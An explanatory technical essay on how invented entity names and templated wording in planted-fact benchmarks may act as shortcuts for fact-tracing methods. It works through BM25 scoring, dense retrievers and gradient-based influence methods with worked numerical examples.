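# Invented names and templated wording as shortcuts in tests of fact tracing

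## How planted facts are used to test fact tracing

A language model learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, and it picks up facts from them. Most models will answer "Warsaw" when asked where Marie Curie was born. Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents from which a model learned such a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the task under that name in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They call a document that taught the fact a "proponent", or more plainly, a source document. The search starts from a query, which can be a question, a sentence with a gap in it ("Marie Curie was born in ___"), or an answer the model gave. A tracing method then ranks the training documents by how likely each is to be a source.

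*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) mentions copyright audits and misinformation forensics as uses for fact tracing. In both, an auditor with a suspicious answer wants a short list of documents to read instead of a whole corpus, but it is hard to tell whether the list is right.

### Why the source of a natural fact is hard to establish

A natural fact is a real fact stated in text that people wrote for their own purposes, and it usually has many possible sources. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Curie's birthplace, which dozens of differently worded articles may state, alongside statements about where other people were born. Among the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues took from Wikipedia abstracts, the average query had 83 proponents, or training examples that state the fact. That count includes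 several versions of the same sentence, each with a different word masked out.

A web-scale corpus is too large to label by hand. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with a corpus of 365 million passages and used a second model to judge whether a passage supported the fact. When they checked those judgements manually, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

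The model may also have learned the fact before the test. In many tests, researchers take an existing model, train it further on a chosen set of documents (fine-tuning) and try to identify which of those documents taught it the fact. If the model could already produce the fact, the answer may be none of them. The model that Akyürek and colleagues used put the right answer among its top three guesses for 24.3% of their natural queries before any fine-tuning. A model can also infer a fact from a document that doesn't state it. In their example, a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a document that gives his birthplace only as "Honolulu".

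The direct check is to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer disappears. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, call this prohibitively expensive and add that even approximate versions need hundreds of retraining runs. Chang and colleagues rule it out for full-scale pretraining. They also found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most shift the model's prediction. Some influential passages only reinforced a common name or a familiar type of relation. So even a perfect list of the documents that state Curie's birthplace might not identify the ones that taught it to the model.

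### Planting a fact

Researchers avoid most of this by adding made-up facts, a method that Akyürek and colleagues call "novel fact injection". One such fact might be that Tavrin Quelsober was born in Warsaw.

A planted fact has to be new to the model. An invented name can turn out to be real, so Li and colleagues had a language model screen their invented titles and discarded any that seemed to match a real person, event or concept. The invented facts must also not interfere with one another, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ran a string search over their invented entities to confirm that none overlapped.

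Researchers then create documents that state the fact. These may be single sentences or whole pages, filled in from a template or written by another language model. Researchers also choose how many to create. Davidson and colleagues wrote ten paraphrased sentences per fact, while Yu and colleagues used between one and fifty documents per fact.

Researchers then usually train an existing model further, with a few passes over text that includes the planted documents. Li and colleagues did this with nine models, making three passes with each.

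Before tracing a fact, the researcher checks that the model learned it, because a fact the model never learned has no source to find. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy on invented facts rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 81% after. Yu and colleagues left the setting with only one document per rule out of their main experiments, because models trained that way answered near chance and their tracing scores would have been meaningless. Davidson and colleagues found that models could confirm an invented fact ("Is it true that...?") earlier in training than they could produce it unprompted, so a yes-or-no check may count a fact as learned too early. The test questions should also not appear in the training text, or the model may have memorised them.

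Last, the method gets the query and a pool of documents to rank. The pool includes the sources of the queried fact and of all the other planted facts. It may also include distractors, which are documents that resemble the query or the source but don't state the fact. Gradient-based methods were too slow to run on the full set, so Akyürek and colleagues ranked a smaller pool for each query, with all the true sources and up to 300 other examples. Their scores are therefore upper bounds on what the same methods would get on the full set.

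Researchers who plant a fact know which group of documents the model could have learned it from, but not which of ten Quelsober documents influenced the model most. The usual scores treat all ten as equally correct.

### Ways to invent an entity

The simplest invented entities are numbered ones, and Akyürek and colleagues made 5,000 of them for the synthetic half of their benchmark. The fourth appears as "entity-4", "4-entity", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV", so a query and its source need not contain the same string. They linked random pairs of entities using relations from real data. This produces queries like "entity-3300 was written in ___", where general knowledge doesn't help because the missing word is another numbered entity.

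A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Yu and colleagues added new tokens to a model's vocabulary, 300 for functions and 101 for answers, then taught the model that function f7 returns v7 whatever the input. Because these tokens were new, no earlier document can have contained them.

Pseudo-words look more like language. In one triplet from Davidson and colleagues, "Hoibalbali" is the cure for a disease named "Blue Striped Axzazari". They made 150 such facts with distinctive names so that a program checking answers for the right string would almost never find it by accident. That is a good reason to use rare names, but it is unrelated to tracing. They studied how models acquire and update facts, and tested no tracing method.

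Planted facts can instead use ordinary-looking names. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) built BioCite, a corpus of fictitious biographies of people such as Lora Johnston, who works at Microsoft Teams. They combined 851 first names with 557 last names, which allows about 474,000 people. Each full name is unique, although its first and last names are common. Every fact fills a template such as "[full name] was born in [city]", and the matching question is "Where was [full name] born?". Each of the 100,000 documents mixes facts about two to four people, and each fact occurs in only one document, apart from copies added later with the sentences shuffled. Facts about the same person are mostly in different documents, so several documents contain the same full name but only one gives the birthplace. Khalifa and colleagues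 used BioCite to train models to cite their own sources by generating a document's identifier, and did not design it for ranking.

The most natural-looking planted text is a full article. Li and colleagues had three language models write encyclopedia entries on invented people, places, organisations and technical concepts, and kept 3,537 after removing near-duplicates and entries on anything that might be real. The answer to a query may be one detail in the middle of an entry about something else.

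### Three families of tracing method

Word-matching methods rank documents by the words they share with the query. The standard one is BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that gives rare words more weight.

Embedding methods turn the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and rank the documents by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. The vectors can come from the hidden layers of the model under study or from a separate text encoder.

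Gradient methods estimate how training on a document would affect the model's answer to a query. A gradient measures how a small change to each of the model's parameters would alter its error on a given text. The simplest method computes one gradient for the query with its answer and another for the document, multiplies the two entry by entry, and adds up the products. The total is high when a training step on the document would make the answer more likely. Influence functions, the oldest of these methods, add a correction for the curvature of the error. Later methods differ mainly in how they approximate that correction and rescale the gradients.

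Neither BM25 nor a separate text encoder uses the model, so given the same query and pool, each returns the same ranking whether or not the model trained on those documents. Both are useful controls because if either scores well, the text alone was enough to find the source.

### Scoring a ranking

Take the query "Where was Tavrin Quelsober born?" and a pool of five documents, two of which are true sources. Suppose a method ranks them like this:

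| Rank | Document | True source? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | No |
| 2 | Warsaw is the native city of Tavrin Quelsober. | Yes |
| 3 | Frédéric Chopin grew up in Warsaw. | No |
| 4 | The Quelsobers were living in Warsaw when Tavrin arrived. | Yes |
| 5 | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | No |

The first true source is at rank 2, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over all queries. If a second query had a true source at the top, the MRR for the two would be (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Results below the first true source don't affect MRR.

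Precision@k is the share of the top k documents that are true sources. Here Precision@3 is 1/3. Recall@k is the share of all true sources that appear in the top k, so Recall@3 is 1/2.

Some papers define "recall" more leniently. Li and colleagues and Chang and colleagues count a query as a full success if any one source appears in the top k, which would make Recall@3 equal to 1 for the same ranking. The synthetic queries of Akyürek and colleagues have 62 proponents each, so a flawless ranking would have a Recall@10 of only 10/62, or about 16%, by the strict definition, but 100% by the lenient one. Yu and colleagues avoid this ceiling by setting k to the number of true sources, N. In the table, N is 2 and Recall@N is 1/2.

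### What would count as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that identifies the source in the test but would not do so for natural facts. Li and colleagues worry that "rare names or distinctive phrases" shared by the source, the question and the response make tracing look easier than it is. Jiao and colleagues say that earlier tests of fact tracing are biased towards detecting lexical overlap, the words that a query and a document share. Both descriptions group rare names with shared phrasing, although either cue can occur without the other.

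One shortcut is a rare name. If an invented person called "Quelsober" appears only in documents planted to state his birthplace, an ordinary text search for his name finds every source of that fact and nothing else. A search for "Marie Curie" returns biographies, histories of physics, and pages about hospitals and streets named after her, and most of these documents don't mention her birthplace. It also misses documents that state her birthplace but use her maiden name, Maria Skłodowska.

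The other cue is shared wording. If one template produced both "Tavrin Quelsober was born in Warsaw" and the test sentence "Tavrin Quelsober was born in ___", the two match word for word up to the gap, even if the name is ignored. In a natural source, the wording might be that Curie "came into the world in a flat on Freta Street", which shares almost nothing with the question. BioCite relies on this cue because a person's name matches several documents and the phrasing helps to pick among them. The Hoibalbali facts have a strong form of the first cue, but the wording around it varies.

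Both cues also occur with real facts. Many real people have names that appear in only a handful of documents, and for them a rare name is valid evidence. Encyclopedias also repeat phrases such as "was born in". The issue is how much more common both cues are in planted tests than in the natural queries those tests stand in for.

The cues might raise the scores of gradient methods, which would then do worse on Curie than their results on Quelsober suggest. Or they might mostly help the BM25 baseline and make gradient methods look weak by comparison. Yu and colleagues note that published benchmarks already disagree on whether BM25 beats influence functions.

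A gap between scores on planted and natural facts could have causes other than the invented names or templated wording. Natural facts are also harder to trace because the model may already know them and the signal may be spread thinly over many documents, which is why people began planting facts. To test whether the name or the wording contributes to the gap, experimenters need to change one and keep everything else the same. For example, they could give Quelsober a common name without changing the phrasing of his documents, or rewrite the documents without changing his name.

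## How BM25 finds a document by its invented name

BM25 scores a document by adding up one number for each query word that the document contains. A missing word adds nothing, and word order makes no difference. The formula has several variants. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets out the one that Lucene, an open-source search library, uses:

score = sum over the query words of IDF × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

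Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, and A is the average document length in the corpus. The searcher chooses k and b, and k is usually between 1.2 and 2. The examples below use k = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

### The parts of the formula

IDF, or inverse document frequency, depends on how many documents contain the word. If the corpus has N documents and n of them contain it, then

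IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

Without the final 1, any word that occurs in more than half the documents would get a negative weight. With it, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains, a word found in most documents has a weight near zero and a word found in only a handful has a large one. Suppose a corpus has one million documents and the words of the running example occur this often:

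| Word | Documents containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Quelsober | 1 | 13.4 |
| Curie | 5,000 | 5.3 |
| born | 100,000 | 2.3 |
| was | 900,000 | 0.1 |

The rest of the formula is a fraction between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of times the word occurs. In a document of average length, it is 0.40 for one occurrence, 0.57 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.87 for ten. This levelling-off is called saturation. Because the fraction never reaches 1, a word can't add more than its IDF to the score. A page that repeats "born" a hundred times still gets less than 2.3 from that word.

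The fraction also depends on the document's length. One occurrence counts for 0.52 in a document half the average length and 0.28 in one twice the average. A long document may contain a word only because it has so many words, but it may also be long because it covers more material. The parameter b sets how heavily the formula penalises length.

The choice of BM25 variant matters little. When Lù compared several implementations on a standard collection of search tasks, most had average scores between 39.7 and 40 out of 100. He attributes the differences to how each program splits text into words, which matters a good deal for invented names.

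### One candidate or five thousand

Suppose the query is "Where was Tavrin Quelsober born?" and the only source is a page of average length containing the sentence "Warsaw is the native city of Tavrin Quelsober". To keep the sums short, this example ignores the first name and the words with almost no weight. The page contains the surname but not the word "born", so it scores 0.40 × 13.4, or about 5.4. No document without the surname can score above 2.3, so the source ranks first however its author phrased the fact.

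The same search works less well for Marie Curie. A page that mentions "Curie" once and contains "born" scores 0.40 × (5.3 + 2.3), or about 3.0, while a page of the same length that mentions "Curie" three times and never discusses her birth scores 3.5. Her surname appears on 5,000 pages. If "born" is as common on those pages as in the whole corpus, about 500 of them contain both words, and some of those give the birthplace of her husband Pierre or her daughter Irène. Adding "Marie" to the query helps to exclude pages about her relatives, but not pages about hospitals and streets named after her.

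Quelsober's source is easy to find because only one document contains his name, not because his name has a weight of 13.4 and "Curie" only 5.3. Both surnames already outweigh "born", so both searches put pages with the right surname near the top. If "Curie" had a weight of 13.4 but still occurred in 5,000 documents, all 5,000 would score higher, and Curie's birthplace would be no easier to find. If 50 of the 5,000 pages state her birthplace, picking a page by surname alone finds a source one time in a hundred.

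Before running a search, a test designer can check how many documents contain an invented name. BM25 programs keep an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* points out that software can look up a word's document count there.

### The right person but the wrong fact

When every document about Quelsober gives his birthplace, as in a test that plants one fact per name, searching for his name is enough to find the documents that state where he was born. Suppose instead that ten documents mention him and only one gives his birthplace. The IDF of "Quelsober" falls slightly, to 11.5, and his name still separates those ten documents from the other 999,990, but it can't distinguish the one that gives his birthplace from the other nine.

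If all ten documents are equally long and mention him once, his name adds 4.6 to each score. The ranking then depends on the other query words, of which only "born" is useful. If the source contains "born" and the other nine don't, the source scores 0.9 higher and ranks first. If the source instead describes Warsaw as his "native city", all ten documents tie, and breaking the tie at random gives an expected reciprocal rank of 0.29.

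Real documents differ in length and in how often they mention a person, and those differences can outweigh "born":

| Document about Quelsober | Score |
|---|---|
| The source: average length, names him once, says he "was born in Warsaw" | 5.5 |
| Page on his career: average length, names him once | 4.6 |
| Page on his career: average length, names him twice | 6.6 |
| Note on his career: half the average length, names him once | 5.9 |

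The source ranks third, although it is the only page that answers the question and contains "born". The high weight of the rare name lowers the source's rank here, because a second mention of "Quelsober" adds 2.0 to a page's score, about twice what "born" adds. A second mention of "Curie" adds 0.9, about the same as "born". A rarer name therefore helps BM25 find documents about the person, but it also makes their ranking depend more on how often each one repeats the name.

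Fact tracing has an advantage over ordinary search because the investigator already knows the model's answer and can include it in the query. Akyürek and colleagues used the whole sentence, including the answer, as their BM25 query. If "Warsaw" occurs in 5,000 documents, adding it to the query raises the source's score from 5.5 to 7.6 and puts the source first in the table. But a page that names Quelsober twice and mentions Warsaw only because he studied there scores 8.7 and ranks above the source.

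BM25 also doesn't account for which words belong together. A planted document might contain the sentences "Tavrin Quelsober repaired clocks" and "Ilse Brandova was born in Prague". Because it has both "Quelsober" and "born", BM25 scores it as high for the original question as a true source of the same length. BioCite's documents, which mix facts about several people, can produce such false matches.

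A rare name therefore narrows the search less when the researcher attaches more facts to it. In Akyürek and colleagues' synthetic data, each numbered entity takes part in ten relations on average. A search for the entity's name alone would return documents about all ten or so relations, so the relation or the answer must also match.

### When the name doesn't match

BM25 treats a name as a string of characters, so it misses a source that refers to the person another way. A biography may introduce Quelsober by his full name and then call him "he", "the clockmaker" or "Tavrin". This matters more when the corpus consists of short passages, because "He was born in Warsaw" can appear in a passage that never names him. BM25 also misses a name that is misspelled or transliterated differently. Planted documents avoid most of these problems when a template puts the full name in every sentence.

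A name can also fail to match because of how a program splits text into words. The last section's example included the sentence "The Quelsobers were living in Warsaw when Tavrin arrived". Without further processing, BM25 treats "Quelsobers" and "Quelsober" as different words, so the surname adds nothing to that document's score. A stemmer fixes this by stripping endings such as the plural "s". In Lù's tests, stemming raised the average score from 38.4 to 39.7, while removing common words such as "was" made almost no difference.

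The rule for splitting text into words could make the same dataset harder or easier for BM25, even though the rule has nothing to do with fact tracing. Akyürek and colleagues split their text at spaces, so "entity-3300" and "3300-entity" were unrelated words. Lù's program instead keeps runs of two or more letters or digits and treats a hyphen as a break, so both forms become the words "entity" and "3300" and match. "Entity-4" loses its single digit and becomes "entity", which matches every entity in the collection and has almost no weight.

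Some BM25 programs split words into smaller pieces, as language models do. "Quelsober" might become "Quel", "so" and "ber", which all occur in other documents, so the invented name becomes less useful for finding its document. Lù suggests that this splitting explains why one BM25 program he tested gave different results, and notes that BM25 works better with whole words.

### False sources that keep the name

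A document can contain the right name and most of the right words and still contradict the fact. If someone adds a page saying Quelsober was born in Kraków, BM25 gives it exactly the same score as an otherwise identical page that says Warsaw, as long as the query leaves out the answer. Including "Warsaw" in the query separates the two pages by only 2.1 points, and a second mention of "Quelsober" on the false page nearly cancels that difference.

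In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with real names. They used VitaminC, a dataset made from Wikipedia revisions, in which one version of a passage supports a claim and another contradicts it. Their pool held 10,000 passages, and they checked the sources for 100 claims by hand. BM25's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55. One claim was that the network of a company called Alloy Digital reached more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's top result was a passage that gave 221 million, which supports the claim, but its second was a nearly identical passage about Alloy's platforms that gave 95 million.

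Chen and colleagues then enlarged the pool tenfold, to 100,000 passages, by adding unrelated ones, and BM25's score fell only from 0.55 to 0.53. The drop was probably small because few of the added passages shared the claims' distinctive words. This suggests that the number of documents with the same name but a different fact is a better guide to a test's difficulty for BM25 than the size of its pool. Chen and colleagues' own method, in which a language model reads a shortlist and judges whether each passage supports the claim, scored 0.91 on the smaller pool.

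### Rare names in embedding-based search

An invented name would favour BM25 in particular if other methods made less use of it, as embedding methods plausibly do. BM25 keeps a separate entry for every word, however rare. A text encoder receives an unfamiliar name as a series of word pieces and has to represent the whole passage in one vector, so two passages about minor Norwegian musicians may end up with similar vectors even when the names are easy to tell apart.

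Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They built a dataset called EntityQuestions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sampled up to 1,000 facts for each of 24 relations and turned each fact into a question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", using one template per relation. They mainly tested DPR, a dense retriever (another name for an embedding-based search system) with one encoder for questions and another for passages. DPR learns from questions paired with passages that answer them. They measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which the answer appears in the 20 highest-ranked passages.

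| Questions | DPR, trained on one dataset (%) | DPR, trained on four datasets (%) | BM25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, an existing benchmark | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Which country was [name] created in? | 21.6 | 28.0 | 21.8 |

DPR did much better than BM25 on the existing benchmark, whose questions resemble those it had trained on, but much worse on most of the simple questions about named entities. The gap was especially large for questions about people, but it wasn't universal, as the last row shows.

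To see whether rarity was responsible, Sciavolino and colleagues grouped entities by how many Wikipedia links pointed to them. DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rare ones, while BM25's accuracy depended less on how common the entity was. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions. Its mistakes often involved similar-looking names. For the Norwegian composer Arve Furset, its top results included passages about the Norse legendary figure Gard Agdi and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For the rock band Mason Proper, it returned passages about George Mason and the history of Freemasonry.

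In a further experiment, the researchers trained DPR on up to 8,000 more birthplace questions. No word from the training facts appeared in the test facts, so the test names were still new to DPR. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [name]?", worked just as well. So DPR could tell unfamiliar names apart after training on that type of question. Most of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder. With only the question encoder retrained, accuracy reached 45.4%, which suggests that the original passage vectors didn't keep the names distinct enough. The extra training also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

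These results only partly carry over to fact tracing. EntityQuestions uses real names, and the score gives credit for any passage that contains the answer. A passage that names Furset's birthplace only as a town where he performed would count as a success. The test mostly shows which method finds passages about the right entity, and is weaker evidence of which finds the sentence that states the fact.

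DPR is also an old system. Later work treats questions about named entities as a special case but barely addresses invented names. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2024) compares both word matching and embeddings with a method that ignores the similarity between question and document and selects documents by the main entities in the question. It reports more accurate answers with this method, which suggests that identifying the entity directly still helped in 2024.

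More recent evidence on embeddings is indirect. In *IdioLink*, Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) tested 24 embedding models on passages that express the same idea with and without an idiom, such as "break the ice" and "ease the tension". The models often failed to match passages by meaning when the wording changed, and relied heavily on shared words and topics. Idioms consist of common words, so the study doesn't show how well these models handle a name like Quelsober. But its results suggest that newer embedding models are probably still affected by matching words, so a shared invented name could help them too.

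Embeddings from the model under study might handle invented names better, because that model trained on the planted documents and because DPR did better on entities from its own training questions. But Akyürek and colleagues got their best embedding results from the model's first layer, which represents each word piece before the model combines it with its context. They concluded that much of the method's success came from lexical similarity. The method's errors suggest the matching was loose. For a query about the composer Kenneth Leighton, two of its top three results were about actresses and artists with the same surname, while BM25's top three all came from a sentence about the composer.

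The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that rare names favour word matching. In 2021, word matching had an advantage on rare names over an encoder that hadn't been trained on the type of question being asked, but the advantage nearly vanished after that training. In a planted test, BM25's lead over an embedding method may therefore depend on whether the encoder was trained on questions like those in the test. An off-the-shelf encoder might do much worse than BM25 on "Where was Tavrin Quelsober born?", while one trained on birthplace questions about other people might do about as well.

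## When a rare name helps gradient-based methods

A matching name can also raise the scores of gradient methods, even though they compare parameter changes instead of words. The simplest gradient score is a sum over all the model's parameters, and the part from the input embeddings comes entirely from tokens that the query and the document share.

### Shared tokens in the input embeddings

A language model's input embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To process a text, the model looks up the rows for the tokens in it and uses no others. Changing an unused row wouldn't change the model's error on that text, so the row's gradient is zero. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, used this to simplify the score. A row can contribute only if both texts contain its token, so

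embedding part of the score = sum over shared tokens of (row gradient from the query) · (row gradient from the document)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

Suppose "Quelsober" is a single token that occurs in only one document. Every other document has a zero gradient on that token's embedding row, so the row can't raise their scores. The row for "Curie" could raise the scores of all 5,000 documents that mention her.

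BM25 gives a shared word a positive weight wherever it occurs, whereas in the embedding sum a shared token's contribution depends on its context and can be negative. Yeh and colleagues give an example from a model that labels comments as toxic or harmless. A training comment that calls someone "too lazy" to fix something shares the word "lazy" with two test comments. In one, which also uses "too lazy" as an insult, the word accounts for 7.6 of a total score of 9.2 (ignoring the minus signs, which arise because the training comment has the opposite label). In the other, which is about "the lazy days of summer", it accounts for only 0.25 of 3.45.

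Word order also matters, because in a left-to-right model a token affects only the predictions that come after it. In "Warsaw is the native city of Tavrin Quelsober", the name comes last, so the gradient on its row comes only from predicting the full stop and any later text. The query's gradient on the same row comes from predicting "Warsaw". The two gradients may have little in common, although BM25 would count the name as a full match.

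That argument follows from how gradients work, but related evidence comes from another part of the network. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. The argument doesn't apply to models that read a whole sentence at once, such as the BERT classifiers that Yeh and colleagues used.

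### Invented names that split into common pieces

"Quelsober" probably wouldn't be a single token, because a model's tokeniser, the program that splits its text, builds unfamiliar names out of common pieces. The splits below are illustrations, not the output of a particular tokeniser:

| Name | Word that BM25 matches | Possible tokens | Does the name have its own row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quelsober | Quelsober | Quel, so, ber | No |
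| entity-3300 | entity-3300, if BM25 splits text at spaces | entity, -, 33, 00 | No |
| f7, added to the vocabulary | f7 | f7 | Yes |

Splitting a name into pieces weakens it as a cue here, as it does in BM25 programs that split words. A document about Quelsober can gain from the rows for "Quel", "so" and "ber", but a document that doesn't contain his name can also gain from the row for "so".

The name still helps somewhat, because the gradient on the row for "ber" depends on the tokens around it. If "ber" follows "Quel" and "so" in both texts, the two gradients are more likely to be similar than if one of the texts is about Bermuda. But this only makes the gradients more or less similar, whereas a row used by only one document has a gradient of exactly zero for every other document.

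The two kinds of matching can differ greatly for numbered entities. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, "entity-3300", "entity-3030" and "entity-3003" all use the same rows, and only context can separate them. "Entity-3300" and "3300-entity" might also share all their tokens. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the forms of their entities, swapping the word and the number may have reduced lexical overlap much more for BM25 than for the model. Switching to Roman numerals probably reduced it for both.

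The function names that Yu and colleagues added to a model's vocabulary are the clearest case of a name with its own embedding row, although they left those rows out of their attribution scores. For an ordinary invented name, a test designer would need to count the documents that contain each piece of the name, as well as those that contain the whole name.

### Output embeddings and the answer

A model also has an output matrix, with one row per token, which it uses to predict the next token. It multiplies its final hidden vector h by each row to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every row affects the error and gets a gradient:

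- the row for the correct token gets −(1 − p) × h, where p is the probability the model gave that token
- the row for any other token gets p × h, where p is that other token's probability

Some models, including the one Yu and colleagues fine-tuned, use the same matrix for input and output, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. In such a model, a document that never mentions Quelsober still has a gradient on the rows that make up his name, so the claim that a unique token can raise only one document is only approximately true. The approximation is good for a rare token. If the model gives the token a probability of one in a million at some position, its row gets only a millionth of h there. Common pieces such as "so" have higher probabilities, so almost any document can have a noticeable gradient on their rows.

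The output matrix also favours documents that contain the answer. In a query, the model normally has to predict "Warsaw", not "Quelsober". Any document in which it has to predict "Warsaw" produces a gradient in the same output row, and the match is strongest when the preceding context is similar. For a question about Quelsober, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would get a high score from the output matrix.

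Akyürek and colleagues noticed that the methods they tested tended to return examples with the same answer as the query, so they made the test harder by adding 100 such examples to each pool. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the top-ranked passages in their tests contained at least part of the answer's name.

### Names in the rest of the network

Some methods leave out the embedding matrices. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token's vector separately. Chang and colleagues used every parameter except the token embeddings.

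In these other layers, a document doesn't need to share a token with the query to get a score. Take a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. At each token position, the gradient of that matrix is the product of two vectors. One is the layer's input, a, and the other, e, describes how the error would change if the layer's output changed. Comparing a position in the query with a position in the document gives

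(a from the query · a from the document) × (e from the query · e from the document)

and the layer's total score adds this up over all pairs of positions. A pair contributes a lot if the inputs are similar and the required corrections are also similar. A shared name tends to make the inputs similar, but so might a different name of the same type. A rare name can therefore help here too, but no document is guaranteed a zero for lacking it.

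Chang and colleagues give an example of such a loose match. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, their method's top result was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California, and the next was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete. The rare real name helped the method find text containing part of the name, but not text about the right person. Partial matches like these were more common for facts that appeared less often in the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed from an association between names and nationalities. If so, the passages did influence the answer, even though they don't state the fact.

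### Document length and normalisation

The plain gradient product favours documents with large gradients, which long documents often have. Many methods therefore use unit normalisation, dividing each gradient by its norm so that only its direction affects the score.

Normalisation makes a name count for more in a short document than in a long one. Suppose the part of a document's gradient that matches the query has size 1 and the unrelated part has size u. After normalisation, the match scores 1/√(1 + u²), which is 0.71 for a one-sentence planted document with u = 1 and 0.10 for an encyclopedia entry with u = 10. Without normalisation, both documents would score 1, and a long page with a weak match could easily outscore them. BM25's length penalty has a similar effect to normalisation.

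The experiments support the view that normalisation matters, although they used real facts and didn't isolate the effect of names. When Akyürek and colleagues removed it from TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products from several saved copies of the model, MRR fell by 0.33 with copies saved during pretraining but by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error, with copies saved during fine-tuning. When Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, normalisation raised the MRR of a plain gradient product from 0.064 to 0.266. In their larger web corpus, searches without it often returned long, irrelevant passages.

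### Curvature weighting as a counterpart of IDF

Influence functions adjust the gradient product for curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move in a given direction. A direction can be a single parameter or a fixed combination of many. The score Grosse and colleagues used is, up to sign,

(query gradient) × (G + λI)⁻¹ × (document gradient)

where G is an approximation to the curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number. Taking the inverse gives more weight to directions with low curvature. The number λ, known as damping, keeps that weight from becoming enormous where the curvature is close to zero.

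This adjustment resembles IDF. One way to estimate the curvature in a direction is to average the squared gradients along it over many documents. Suppose each word has its own direction, with a gradient of 1 in documents that contain the word and 0 in all others. If n of N documents contain the word, the curvature is n/N and the weight is 1/(n/N + λ). For the corpus of one million documents from the last section:

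| Word | Documents | IDF | Weight without damping | Weight with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quelsober | 1 | 13.4 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| Curie | 5,000 | 5.3 | 200 | 167 |
| born | 100,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 9.9 |
| was | 900,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Now take a query whose gradient is 1 in both the "Quelsober" and "born" directions. The source reads "Tavrin Quelsober is a native of Warsaw", with a gradient of 1 for the name and 0 for "born". A page about someone else repeats "born", with a gradient of 0 for the name and 3 for "born". The plain product gives the source 1 and the other page 3, so the wrong page ranks first. With the damped weights, the source scores 999 and the other page about 30.

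IDF grows with the logarithm of N/n, while the undamped curvature weight grows in proportion to N/n. The curvature weight therefore favours "Quelsober" over "Curie" by a factor of 5,000, compared with 2.5 for IDF. Damping reduces the factor of 5,000 to 6, but it also makes the weights of very rare words almost equal. A name in 50 documents would have a damped weight of 952, close to the 999 for a name in one document, although its IDF would be only 9.9.

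The choice of damping can therefore change how much a planted name helps, and practice varies. Yu and colleagues used almost no damping for EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, but for two other methods used damping equal to a thousandth of the average curvature in each block of parameters.

This example is derived from the formula under a generous assumption. In a real model, a name rarely has a direction to itself, and practical methods only approximate the curvature. Curvature weighting also boosts directions that are rare for other reasons, such as a typing error or piece of formatting that appears in few documents.

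The measured gains from curvature weighting are smaller than they might appear from the table. In Chang and colleagues' tests, adding a curvature estimate to normalised gradients raised MRR from 0.266 to 0.290. Rescaling each parameter by its typical gradient size, a simpler correction of the same kind, gave 0.300, and using both gave 0.295. Estimating the curvature partly on the queries themselves helped more, raising MRR from 0.295 to 0.365. All the queries used a limited set of templates, and some top results had largely matched their wording. Including the queries in the estimate lowered the weight of directions that many of them shared, much as IDF lowers the weight of "was". This probably left relatively more weight on names and other details specific to one query.

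### Random projection

A gradient for a model with billions of parameters is too large to store for every document, so many methods multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the similarity between gradients, but it mixes each gradient's entries together, so a document without the name loses the exact zeros in the name's row.

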